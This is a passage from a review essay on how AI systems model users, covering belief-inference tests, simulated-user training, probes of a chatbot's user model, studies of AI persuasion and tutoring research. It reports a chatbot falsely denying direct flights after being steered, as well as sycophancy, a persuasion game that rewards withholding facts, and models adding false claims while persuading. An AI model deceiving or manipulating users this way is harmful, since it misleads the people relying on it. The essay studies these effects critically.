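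An assistant with wrong information about a user can do worse than one with no explicit user model. When Ruan and colleagues gave models the user's actual belief and background, the models' solutions generally improved. But when the belief and background came from a different case, average scores fell for every model they tested.

The user is mistaken in every BASIS case, so the test can't measure how often models attribute false beliefs to users who don't hold them. A model that always treated the user as mistaken would not score any lower for it. Outside the test, that model would also treat the juror as mistaken, even though she has watched the cabs on her corner and has a good reason for answering 80%. The test would be more informative if some of the users were right.

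BASIS also mostly tests false beliefs about a situation, such as which copy of Python is running. It is therefore more relevant to the position that systems should model what people know and misunderstand than to NAG's curves for overconfidence and base-rate neglect. Models were generally worse at inferring a user's background than her beliefs. This may be another reason to start with her beliefs, although the two scores came from different checklists.

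### Predicting an opponent

A player who misjudges an opponent in a game loses points, so researchers can test whether a model uses its inferences about an opponent without having to ask the model about them. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models and 251 people play two games against computer algorithms.

In one game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an algorithm plays the employer and chooses whether to inspect. Over 150 rounds, the algorithm adapts to the employee and accounts for how its choices will affect what the employee does next. GPT-5 did about as well as the human players. In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 did better than people and adapted to opponents who reasoned at three different depths.

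The researchers also told some older models to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. This raised GPT-4.1's average payoff per round from 18.5 to 27.8 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4. The result seems similar to the improvement in BASIS, where models also did better when told to think about the other party.

But Gemini's predictions were significantly worse than chance, so understanding its opponent can't explain its higher payoff. DeepSeek also earned more, although its predictions were no better than chance. Groups that switched moves more often tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive. Prompting a system to consider what someone is thinking can improve its behaviour without making it better at working out what they think. This is less likely to explain the BASIS results, because information about the wrong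 user made solutions worse.

The games provide little evidence about how well AI systems can model users. The algorithms follow fixed rules and the player sees the result of every round, whereas a system that explains something to a juror gets no score, even if the juror nods. Predicting an opponent is also easier than planning what to say to change someone's mind, a skill that a task called MindGames tests.

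### Training on simulated users

If models can infer a user's beliefs but often don't act on those inferences, training might help. But suitable training examples are hard to find, because conversation records don't include what the user was thinking. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Mind2Dialogue* by inventing the users.

Their simulator gives each user a background and a hidden state, which includes her values, unresolved goals, current worries and mood. (Inferring real people's moods has difficulties of its own.) Each turn of a conversation then has three steps:

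1. The simulator updates the hidden state in light of the conversation so far.
2. It writes the user's next message from that state.
3. An assistant called the Oracle, which can see the hidden state, writes a reply.

A smaller model, the student, then trains on the conversations and the Oracle's replies but never sees the hidden states. It has to learn which clues in the conversation call for which reply. In the ideal case, it learns an average of what the Oracle would do:

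P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(state | conversation) × P(reply | conversation, state)

The sum runs over all the hidden states that could have produced the conversation. So the student can't infer more than the conversation reveals, and where the conversation is ambiguous, it learns how common each state was in the simulator. If half of the simulated jurors who answer 80% misread the figure and half neglect the base rate, the student will learn to treat the two mistakes as equally likely. If nine out of ten real jurors who give that answer misread the figure, the student will underestimate how likely that mistake is.

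Wang and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 8,244 examples. The models improved by 27 to 41 percentage points on a test of whether their replies respected preferences a user had expressed earlier. Two of them also got better at predicting what characters in short stories would believe and do. The third, OLMo, got 7 to 8 points worse at both, so learning to respect users' preferences doesn't necessarily make a model better at reasoning about minds.

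In another experiment, training Llama only on questions and answers about the simulated users raised its average score on theory-of-mind tests from 40.5 to 52.3, but slightly lowered its score for replies that respected preferences, from 24.5 to 22.7. Training it only on the Oracle's conversations raised the preference score to 66. BASIS showed the same gap between knowing about a user and acting on that knowledge. These seem to be partly separate skills, and it helps to train the second one directly.

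Tests with simulated users can show whether a student has learned to recover the states the simulator assigned, but not whether real people have such states or express them in the same way. Wang and colleagues describe the states as control variables, "not measurements of a real user's mental state". Human reviewers approved 98% of a sample of the conversations, but they judged coherence and consistency, which a fictional conversation can also have.

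The tests came from other researchers, so the students weren't just repeating their training material. But the reported evaluation didn't measure what any real user believed before or after talking to a student.

Simulated users may also be too rational to stand in for people who reason badly. Liu and colleagues asked language models to predict people's choices and also to choose as if they were the participants. In both cases, the models' answers were more rational than people's actual choices. A simulator built on such a model might produce jurors who make too few mistakes, or only the well-known ones. Newer models may be better, but someone would have to check them against real people.

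A more convincing check would use people whose beliefs researchers had measured separately. Brown and Burton used their models of faulty subtraction to predict which wrong answer a pupil would give to the next problem. Researchers could ask a trained assistant to predict how a juror would answer a second cab problem, then compare the prediction with the juror's actual answer. Tang and colleagues came close when they predicted how 143 people would rank views of a fictional venue.

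### Reading the user model from inside the system

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a way to read parts of a chatbot's implicit model of the user and show them to the user. A chatbot's own account of what it has inferred may be wrong, because language models are unreliable when they describe how they arrived at their output.

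Chen and colleagues used linear probes on the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B. As the model processes a conversation, it produces lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that the user is over 64. The weights come from training on conversations where the answer was already known.

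Real conversations labeled with the user's age, gender, education level and social class are scarce, so the researchers had language models play users who differed in these traits. They added the words "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message and read the activations at that point. On simulated conversations set aside for testing, the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

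A probe might pick up information that has no effect on the model's replies. To test this, the researchers pushed the activations towards a particular attribute, such as low social class, and asked questions whose answers might depend on it. The replies changed in the expected direction in at least 93% of cases for each attribute. For example, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights after the researchers pushed its activations towards low social class.

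This is more serious than a change of tone. The system would have given the user a false statement because of a guess about her, and she would have had no way of knowing. Chen and colleagues also worry about sycophancy, where a system tells people what it predicts they want to hear.

Their dashboard, TalkTuner, shows the four guesses beside the chat and lets the user change them. Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, used it to get advice on clothes, travel and exercise. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Across all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

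The probe's accuracy fell from above 94% on simulated users to 78% on real ones, which is a warning about validating a system on simulations. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks and the lengths of the conversations differed. Some apparent errors also came from the chatbot rather than the probe. One man saw that the dashboard listed him as a woman, but the chatbot was suggesting dresses to him, so the probe had correctly read the chatbot's mistaken guess about his gender.

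Participants used the controls to find out how much the chatbot's answers depended on its guesses about them. When one man set his social class to low, the chatbot cut the ten-day trip he had asked for to eight days. Three participants noticed that they got more detailed answers when the chatbot treated them as men. Participants generally liked being able to see and change the guesses, but five were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot make them at all.

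Later research has tried to read and change more of the user model. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that learns from ordinary conversations without external labels, using the language model as its own teacher. The method extracts a compact representation of the user that researchers can read, alter and put back. When they changed what the model had inferred about a user's intentions, it became more or less likely to answer the same request. The implicit user model can therefore affect whether someone gets an explanation, as well as how it is worded.

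No one has shown that either method can detect the kind of mistake the juror makes. Age and education are broad traits with many clues in ordinary conversation, whereas reading "80% reliable" backwards is a specific misconception that might appear in one sentence. To train a probe for it, researchers would need conversations whose speakers are known to have it. They would also have to check that the probe responds to the misconception and not just to any mention of witnesses, much as they would have to check what the variables in Alice's poker program stand for.

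Letting users correct the dashboard works well for facts they know about themselves. Someone whom a chatbot mistakes for a teenager can easily correct the error. But if the dashboard showed that the juror had misread the 80%, she would probably think the dashboard was wrong and change it. A dashboard for misconceptions could borrow a rule from Thomson and Mitrovic's tutoring program and make her answer a question before she could change it, such as how often the witness would be right when he said "blue".

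## Does knowing the user make an explanation more persuasive?

A system could identify the juror's mistake correctly and still fail to change her mind. The tests of NAG and ARGUS on real readers didn't compare tailored arguments with untailored ones. Researchers who have made that comparison report anything from a clear benefit to almost none. These researchers measured changes in people's beliefs and choices, not in their understanding.

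### Recommending a house

Carenini and Moore (2001), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring on Evaluative Argument*, ran one of the earliest comparisons, using a program called GEA that recommends houses. A questionnaire first measures what each buyer cares about. GEA then estimates how much she would value a house:

value = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much she likes one feature of the house, such as its distance from work. Each w is the importance she gives that feature, and the weights add up to 1. GEA includes only the features that count strongly for or against the house. For a buyer who cares most about location, it described one house as safe, close to work and convenient for the shops, and called its quality "good". For a buyer who likes Victorian architecture, it began with the same house's quality and called it "excellent".

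In the experiment, 30 people each chose their four favourite houses from a set. The program then made up a new house to suit each person. Ten were told only that the house was for sale, ten read an argument tailored to their own preferences, and ten read one tailored to an average buyer who cares equally about everything. Everyone could see all the facts about the house on the screen.

Carenini and Moore measured how many standard deviations each person's rating of the new house was above or below her average for the houses on her list of favourites. If she rated those houses 8, 7, 7 and 5, and the new one was one of the 7s, the score was about 0.2. The average score was 0.88 with a tailored argument, 0.33 with an untailored one and 0.25 with none. The tailored argument did significantly better than the untailored one (p = 0.04, so a gap this large would be fairly unlikely if tailoring made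 no difference) and better than no argument (p = 0.03). People who read the tailored argument spent 2 minutes 44 seconds looking at other houses afterwards, compared with 3 minutes 56 seconds for those who read no argument.

Each group had ten people, so one or two unusual buyers could have caused much of the difference. Carenini and Moore found no significant differences on their other measures, including whether people added the new house to their list.

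GEA models people's values, not their reasoning errors. This makes tailoring easier to justify, because someone who hates commuting really does have more reason to buy a house close to work. In the cab problem, by contrast, the juror's values have no bearing on whether 41% is the right answer.

### A game about what to say

GEA used a questionnaire to find out what people wanted. A persuader without one has to find this out and plan what to say accordingly. This ability is called planning theory of mind. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames to test it.

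A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose A. The target doesn't know four of them and starts out preferring C.

In one example, the proposals are about language models, which the target wants to be safe, quick to develop and trusted by the public. Suppose a proposal gets one point for each effect she likes and loses one for each she dislikes. The scores in the table are consistent with the example, although some of the effects behind them are invented.

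| What the target knows | A | B | C | Her choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only what she knew at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, because she keeps her first choice in a tie |
| Also that C makes the models less safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All nine facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

To win, the persuader has to disclose two particular facts and withhold B's advantages, so an honest explainer who gives the target all the relevant facts will lose. The game rewards behaviour that nobody would want from a system explaining its reasons. But it is a good test of user modelling, because a persuader who knows nothing about the target will rarely pick the right two facts.

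How rarely can be worked out. Suppose a persuader discloses n of the nine facts at random, possibly repeating some. Two facts are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference, so the chance of winning is

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The bracketed term is the chance of including both necessary facts, given that neither harmful one comes up. Their product is highest, about 7.5%, at n = 6.

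In the original version, the target is a "naively rational" bot. It adds up the points correctly, believes every fact it receives and ignores rhetoric. It answers questions about its knowledge and values but never volunteers anything. In the revealed condition, the persuader sees the bot's knowledge and values on screen, so one well-chosen message is enough to win. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask the bot for this information.

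OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its revealed games, but in hidden games it did no better than chance, which Moore and colleagues generously set at 10%. The 124 human players won 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones, though individual results ranged from never persuading the bot to persuading it every time. People asked about everything the bot knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while no language model did so in more than 23%.

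### When the target is a person

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a newer model, OpenAI's o3, and added human targets. The first of its three experiments used the bot again. In the second, people took the bot's place and earned a bonus for choosing well according to values the researchers had assigned them. In the third, people acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table gives two figures wherever the conditions differ, hidden first and revealed second.

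| Target | Persuader | Success | Questions per game | Facts disclosed per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Rational bot | o3 | 6%, 65% | 4.7, 3.3 | 5.3, 4.0 |
| 1. Rational bot | People | 29%, 22% | 6.1, 3.4 | 2.5, 2.4 |
| 2. People with assigned values | o3 | 51%, 66% | 0.4, 2.2 | 4.4, 3.7 |
| 2. People with assigned values | People | 34%, 35% | 1.6, 1.4 | 1.9, 1.7 |
| 3. People with their own values | o3 | 43%, 94% | 0.6, 1.1 | 5.1, 4.9 |
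| 3. People with their own values | People | 37%, 54% | 1.3, 1.3 | 2.6, 1.8 |

o3 was much better than people at working out what to say to the bot when it could see the bot's knowledge and values, but much worse when it had to ask about them. In one game where these were hidden, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and increasing public trust. The bot wanted neither, but o3 didn't ask what it wanted until the fourth message, and by then o3 had given it good reasons to reject A. o3 later claimed that one effect was about ten points and the others about three, although the game doesn't give effects any size.

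Difficulty understanding minds may be only part of the reason for this failure. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 might also have had trouble planning several steps ahead, keeping track of facts, or dealing with a conversation partner that volunteers no information.

The problem mostly disappeared when o3 talked to people. In the second experiment, it won 51% of hidden games while asking fewer than one question in every two games. To test whether the facts alone explained these wins, Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after each conversation. The bot would have switched to o3's proposal in only 2% of the hidden games.

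The data from the second experiment don't support the explanation that o3 talked people into bad choices. People made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20%, a better one in 19%, and never a worse one. Part of the difference came from ties, where the bot keeps its first choice but a person may be willing to go along with the persuader. People also volunteered what they wanted. A target who asks which option is best for the environment has told the persuader what she values, so a system can learn much of what it needs by letting her speak.

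### Seventeen games out of eighteen

Moore and colleagues conclude that effective persuasion doesn't need planning theory of mind. Their second experiment is consistent with this, since o3 did about as well in the hidden condition as in the revealed one. But in the third, o3's success rate rose from 43% to 94% when it had access to the target's survey answers. Together, these results could reasonably suggest that people are easy to persuade without a user model and even easier with one.

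The 94% warrants caution. It comes from 18 games, of which o3 won 17, and the 43% comes from 23 games, of which it won 10. The results for human persuaders in that experiment come from 48 and 57 games. The researchers also discarded every game in which the target's first choice didn't match her survey answers, which removed 72% of o3's completed hidden games and 78% of its revealed ones. When they put those games back, the difference between the two conditions was no longer significant, but the finding that o3 beat human persuaders in the revealed condition still held.

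The discarded games were the ones where the survey had failed to predict what the target wanted, so the 18 remaining games were with people whom the user model described fairly well. The benefit may be real but limited to cases where the user model is accurate. This would fit the BASIS test, where models did worse when given information about the wrong user. With so few games, though, the apparent benefit could also be luck.

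The results for o3 are also getting old, since OpenAI released it in April 2025. Nobody seems to have published MindGames results for a newer model. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test, in which models have to give others beliefs through actions instead of words. In the story of Sally's marble, for example, a model might have to make Sally believe that the marble is in the basket when it is in the box, which it could do by sending her out of the room before moving the marble.

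GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 such tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. All the models, like the people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. So at least one newer model can plan around what others will see and believe. But the characters do as they are told, and their beliefs follow from what they have seen. This makes the task similar to the revealed condition, where o3 already did well, and it doesn't test whether GPT-5 would ask a reluctant stranger the right questions.

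### Personal data and political opinions

Much larger trials have tested whether personal data helps a language model change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

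In some conversations, the model had personal data about the participant. The simplest method gave it the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it. Other methods added nine details, such as age, gender and political party, and either trained models on conversations labelled with all this information or used it to pick the most promising of several possible replies. On average, personalisation increased the change in opinion by 0.43 percentage points, and no method increased it by more than one point.

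Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence had a much larger effect, changing opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the different instructions, each additional claim that a fact-checker could verify was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. At that rate, knowing about the person had the same effect as adding between one and two claims. Psychological techniques such as moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, changed opinions less than the basic instruction did.

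Models were also less accurate when instructed to use facts. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling a Llama model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because the models ran out of true claims to make.

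In this trial, the models without personal data still had a conversation with each person, usually about seven turns long, and could respond to whatever the person said. The 0.43 points are therefore only the added benefit of having data in advance. This is good evidence that a system needs no user model beyond what it learns in the conversation, at least when the aim is to change political opinions.

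A smaller experiment seemed to show a large benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a topic with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received sociodemographic data about the participant. When GPT-4 with this data and human opponents differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Equivalently, the odds of greater agreement were 81% higher, because 64.4 divided by 35.6 is 1.81.

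That figure compares a personalised AI with a human, so it combines the effect of the personal data with the effect of debating a machine. The effect of the data alone is the difference between GPT-4 with it and GPT-4 without it. The original article reported that this difference was also statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The odds were 49% higher with personal data, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher (p = 0.07). The experiment is therefore compatible with a large benefit or none, and doesn't contradict the much more precise estimate from the political trials.

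### Answering someone's own reasons

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that personalised conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The effects in two experiments were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which is unusually large for a single conversation. Many psychologists think people hold on to conspiracy theories for reasons other than evidence, which would seem to make the beliefs hard to change with plain facts.

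The follow-up, *Just the Facts* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), investigated why. Participants named a conspiracy theory they found convincing and described the evidence that had persuaded them. A language model turned each account into a one-sentence statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI system that argued against the theory, and rated the statement again.

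Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the exchange at a time, across two experiments with 2,193 people. They told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. In other conditions, they instructed the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, or to make its replies about half as long. Some participants read a single tailored message instead of having a conversation. The AI remained persuasive in all of these conditions. Only an instruction to persuade without evidence or rational argument substantially reduced the effect.

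This counts against the idea that people gave in because the AI was friendly, seemed neutral or wore them down over many turns. It also suggests that believers were more responsive to evidence than one would expect from a list of biases. Wood and Porter found something similar when they looked for the backfire effect.

It doesn't settle whether tailoring matters, because everyone in the treatment groups explained their reasons first, and even the single message was tailored. Suppose one person doubts the Moon landings because the flag seems to wave and another because of the shadows in the photographs. A message about the flag might convince the first but not the second. To measure the benefit of tailoring, researchers could send half the participants a message written for somebody else who believes the same theory. If it worked as well as one written for them, facts about the theory would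 be enough.

Costello and colleagues attribute the AI's success to good, relevant counterevidence, and think people might do as well with such evidence. If they are right about relevance, the useful part of the user model is a short list of what someone believes and why. This is close to the position that systems should model users' knowledge and misconceptions, and it doesn't require an explanation of why people believe conspiracy theories.

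### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system with human persuaders in four experiments and 18,978 conversations. One might expect experienced persuaders to beat the AI if understanding the listener were the key to persuasion. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000 for coming first.

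Language models that argued with information were more persuasive than every human group. They beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, the canvassers by 5.9, the tournament's best by 5.6 and the debaters by 4.6. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but they were still 4.1 points less persuasive than the AI.

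When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It normally sent replies of nearly 300 words in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. If the AI had been persuasive because it understood its listeners better, it should have kept some of its advantage in the shorter messages.

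The human persuaders' methods support the same conclusion. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. But the persuaders chose their own methods, so those who listened may have had fewer facts to offer.

The experiments also give no reason to think that listeners will notice false claims. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. A system that tried only to persuade the juror might therefore do well by making many claims about witnesses and cabs, some of them false, without finding out why she said 80%.

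In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude's instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. A friend or a family doctor may know someone far better than a canvasser can after ten minutes, and the experiments don't show how an AI system would compare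 with them.

### Why the results on personalisation differ

The answer depends partly on which personal data the system has. Age, education and party are poor guides to why a particular person disagrees with something. Two jurors could match on all three and both answer 80%, although one has never heard of base rates and the other has misread the court's test. A system that knew only their demographics would have no reason to explain the problem to them differently. Personality scores have the same weakness. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ChatGPT wrote personalised adverts for a weekend in Rome and a pair of trainers, based on personality questionnaires that people had filled in months earlier. Those scores might suggest whether to mention nightlife or museums, but they can't reveal what someone has misunderstood.

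The preferences that GEA collected are more useful than demographic data because they determine which features of a house are reasons to buy it. The reasons that Costello and colleagues collected are useful in a similar way, since they show which claims the system has to answer. Both help the system choose what to say, whereas demographic data mostly helps it guess how to phrase it.

This explanation is incomplete, because the political trials didn't rely on demographics alone. The simplest method gave the model people's own explanations of their views, and that barely helped either. One likely reason is that the other models soon received the same explanations in conversation. Policy opinions may also depend less on any one factual claim than belief in a conspiracy theory does. Rejecting a conspiracy theory's main evidence leaves little to support it, but someone who opposes a tax for four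 reasons can concede one and still oppose it.

Comparing conversations with single messages gives some support to the first of these reasons. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. In the conspiracy experiments, a single message worked about as well as a conversation, but people had already written down why they believed the conspiracy theory. Perhaps a conversation is useful partly because it reveals those reasons, and adds less once the system has them. The two sets of studies also differed in topic and message length, so this is only a guess.

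None of these trials gave a system an error model, so they don't test Korb and colleagues' case for one. MindGames comes closest, because its bot behaves like a NAG user with all three error factors switched off. People departed from the bot's choices in 39% of games in the second experiment, but never in a way that left them worse off. A system that modelled them as poor reasoners would have been wrong. But the game only requires people to add up a few advantages and disadvantages, and someone who does that well might still answer 80% to the cab problem.

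## Does knowing the user make an explanation better understood?

A persuasion trial would count the juror who accepts 41% for the wrong reason as a success, but a follow-up question about a report of "green" would reveal her mistake. Teachers ask follow-up questions like this all the time. Since the 1980s, researchers have compared teaching based on a diagnosis of each pupil's mistake with teaching that isn't. Most of this work is on arithmetic, algebra and statistics, where a new problem quickly shows whether someone has learned the method.

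### Explaining the mistake or repeating the method

The best-known comparison is a series of three studies on high-school algebra that Derek Sleeman and colleagues published in 1989, summarised in *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring* (Nicolson, 1992). In model-based remediation, the tutor identified the type of error a pupil had made and explained why it was wrong. In reteaching, the tutor just explained the correct procedure again, whatever the error. Both methods worked better than no remediation, but neither worked better than the other. Sleeman and colleagues concluded that where teaching consists mainly of rules and procedures, a conventional program should be as effective as one that diagnoses errors.

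Model-based remediation and reteaching are more alike than their names suggest. Moore and Sleeman (1988), in *Enhancing PIXIE's Tutoring Capabilities*, describe an algebra program that offers both. In one example, a pupil gets from 7x = 2 × 2 to 7x = 4 and then writes x = 4. For model-based remediation, PIXIE displays the working she seems to have used and asks whether she did something like it. If she says yes, it tells her that she divided only one side of the equation by 7, then shows her the correct working, which ends in x = 4/7. For reteaching, it shows only the correct working. A pupil who compares that working with her own has a fair chance of spotting the mistake without help.

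As in subtraction, different mistakes in algebra can produce the same answer, which makes diagnosis harder. Suppose two pupils solving 3x + 4x = 21 both turn the left side into 2x + 7 and get 14. One correctly subtracts the 7 to get 2x = 14, but then divides only the left side by 2. The other adds the 7 instead of subtracting it, gets 2x = 28 and divides correctly. PIXIE could distinguish them by setting 6x + 3x = 36, where their methods lead to 27 and 22.5. Other pairs of mistakes give the same answer to every equation of a given form. For example, a pupil who reads 3x = 5 as x + 3 = 5 and subtracts 3 from only the left side gets 5, as does a pupil who divides only the left side by 3. On harder problems, PIXIE had up to 12 routes to a single wrong answer.

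Asking pupils to confirm a diagnosis didn't always help, because they often rejected working that was more detailed than their own. For example, PIXIE might subtract 4 from both sides and write out the resulting zero, when the pupil had moved the 4 across and changed its sign. She would say no even if PIXIE had diagnosed her error correctly, and PIXIE would then reteach the problem.

Experts may also describe the same student differently. Two researchers on the project read one student's records. One concluded that the student had some difficulty understanding fractions, and the other that the student didn't understand how to get from ax = b to x = b/a. The first diagnosis calls for a lesson on fractions, and the second for practice with a single rule.

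### What human tutors notice

When researchers compared human tutors' judgments with what their students believed, they found that the tutors could judge how much of the correct account a student had grasped but were very poor at working out what the student believed instead. Student tutors overestimated how much the people they taught had understood correctly and underestimated how much they had wrong.

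Suppose a pupil thinks that blood flows from the heart to the body and straight back. Her tutor may notice that she hasn't mentioned the lungs and tell her about them. But he may not realise that she has a complete, mistaken picture of the circulation, in which blood has no reason to go to the lungs. If he asks whether she understands, she will probably say yes, but pupils' answers to that question are a poor guide to what they understand.

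People nevertheless learn a lot from tutors, so much of the benefit presumably comes from something other than accurate diagnosis. In *Learning from human tutoring*, Chi, Siler and colleagues considered three possible sources: what the tutor does, what the student works out for herself, and the interaction between them. In one study, they had tutors prompt students instead of giving explanations and feedback, and the students learned just as much. A tutor needs to know very little about a student to ask "why do you think that?", since the student mostly finds the gap in her understanding herself.

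This supports the position that an explainer needs no model of the user beyond the conversation, though here the tutors asked the questions, so the students didn't have to know what to ask.

### Switching the diagnosis off

Researchers can make a cleaner comparison with a program, because they can switch off its diagnosis and leave the rest unchanged. Nicolson did this with SUMIT, an arithmetic program he had developed with an experienced teacher. He split a class of nine-year-olds into two groups matched on a written subtraction test and gave each child two 30-minute sessions.

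Both versions of SUMIT stop a child who enters a wrong digit and wait for the right one. Suppose she is adding 37 and 58 and enters 8 instead of 9 in the tens column. The diagnostic version infers that she forgot the 1 she carried and reminds her to add it. The other version tells her "Bad luck, please try again", and explains the correct method after three errors on the same sum.

Scores rose by 0.75 standard deviations in the group with diagnosis and by 0.30 in the group without, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The diagnosed group did eliminate significantly more of its bugs once Nicolson left out the children who had scored 29 or 30 out of 30 at the start. A few weak pupils, including one who went from 5 right answers to 30, accounted for most of the effect.

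Nicolson suggests several reasons why he found a benefit and Sleeman and colleagues didn't. SUMIT's messages were very short, while the algebra tutors' explanations of errors were long and left less time for the correct method. SUMIT also drew on a large collection of mistakes that children had made with an earlier version of the program. He also thinks diagnosis may help weaker pupils in particular. A strong pupil who makes a slip only needs to know that something is wrong, but a weak pupil who is only told to "try again" may invent a faulty rule to get past the problem.

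All of these are plausible, but the two versions also differed in how soon they gave useful help. A child in the diagnostic group got a specific hint after her first error, while a child in the other group might have to fail three times first. To find out whether the diagnosis itself mattered, Nicolson would have needed a third version that explained the correct method after the first error. A reminder to add the carried 1 is also good advice for anyone who has just made a mistake in that column, whatever the cause.

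### Modelling what someone has learned

Some of the most widely used tutoring programs have detailed user models that leave out misconceptions. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes "cognitive tutors" for programming and mathematics. About 150 American schools were using the algebra and geometry courses at the time. These programs check each step, give advice on request and estimate which rules the student knows. They "do not generally try to diagnose student misconceptions", because their designers want students to have every chance to work out for themselves what went wrong.

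The estimates come from a method called knowledge tracing. For each rule, the program starts with a probability K that the student already knows it. It also has a probability S that she slips and gets a step wrong despite knowing the rule, and a probability G that she guesses right without knowing it. After a correct step, Bayes' theorem gives

P(knows the rule, given a correct step) = K(1 − S) / [K(1 − S) + (1 − K)G]

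The program then adds a small amount for the chance that she has just learned the rule. Suppose K is 50%, S is 10%, G is 20% and the chance of learning at each step is 10%. One correct step raises the estimate to about 84%, and a mistake lowers it to 20%. Two correct steps in a row raise it from 50% to 96%, above the 95% she needs to move on.

A tutor like this would quickly detect that the juror wasn't using base rates, but not whether she had never heard of them or had misread "80% reliable". In either case it would give her more problems. Corbett and colleagues report that students with cognitive tutors finished their problems in as little as a third of the usual time, and scored up to a letter grade higher on tests than students who completed standard exercises. Those comparisons tested whole systems, which also give immediate feedback and hints, so the gains can't all be credited to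 the model of the student.

In *SMART*, Shute (1995) tried to measure how much the learner model contributed to Stat Lady, a program that taught 77 elements of descriptive statistics, such as sorting data and building a frequency table. SMART estimates the probability that a learner has mastered each element from how much help the learner needs. If the estimate is 0.50 and the learner solves a problem with one level of help, it rises to 0.67. The estimates were fairly accurate, and on their own they accounted for 54% of the variation in final test scores.

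For one group of learners, Shute switched off the features that acted on these estimates. Another group kept them, so Stat Lady skipped what those learners already knew, retaught any element whose estimate was low and falling, and required mastery before they could move on.

| | Estimates not used | Estimates used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learners | 104 | 100 |
| Average score before | 43.5% | 49.8% |
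| Average score after | 74.9% | 82.1% |
| Average time with the tutor | 4.4 hours | 7.6 hours |

Final scores, adjusted for initial scores, were significantly higher when Stat Lady used the estimates (p < 0.05). This is the best evidence here that a detailed model of a learner improves understanding, but it's weaker than it looks. The unadjusted gains were almost the same, at 31.4 and 32.3 points. Shute didn't assign learners to the two versions at random, because they came from two successive studies, and she calls the results preliminary. Learners also spent 73% more time with the tutor when it used the estimates, which alone could explain a modest improvement.

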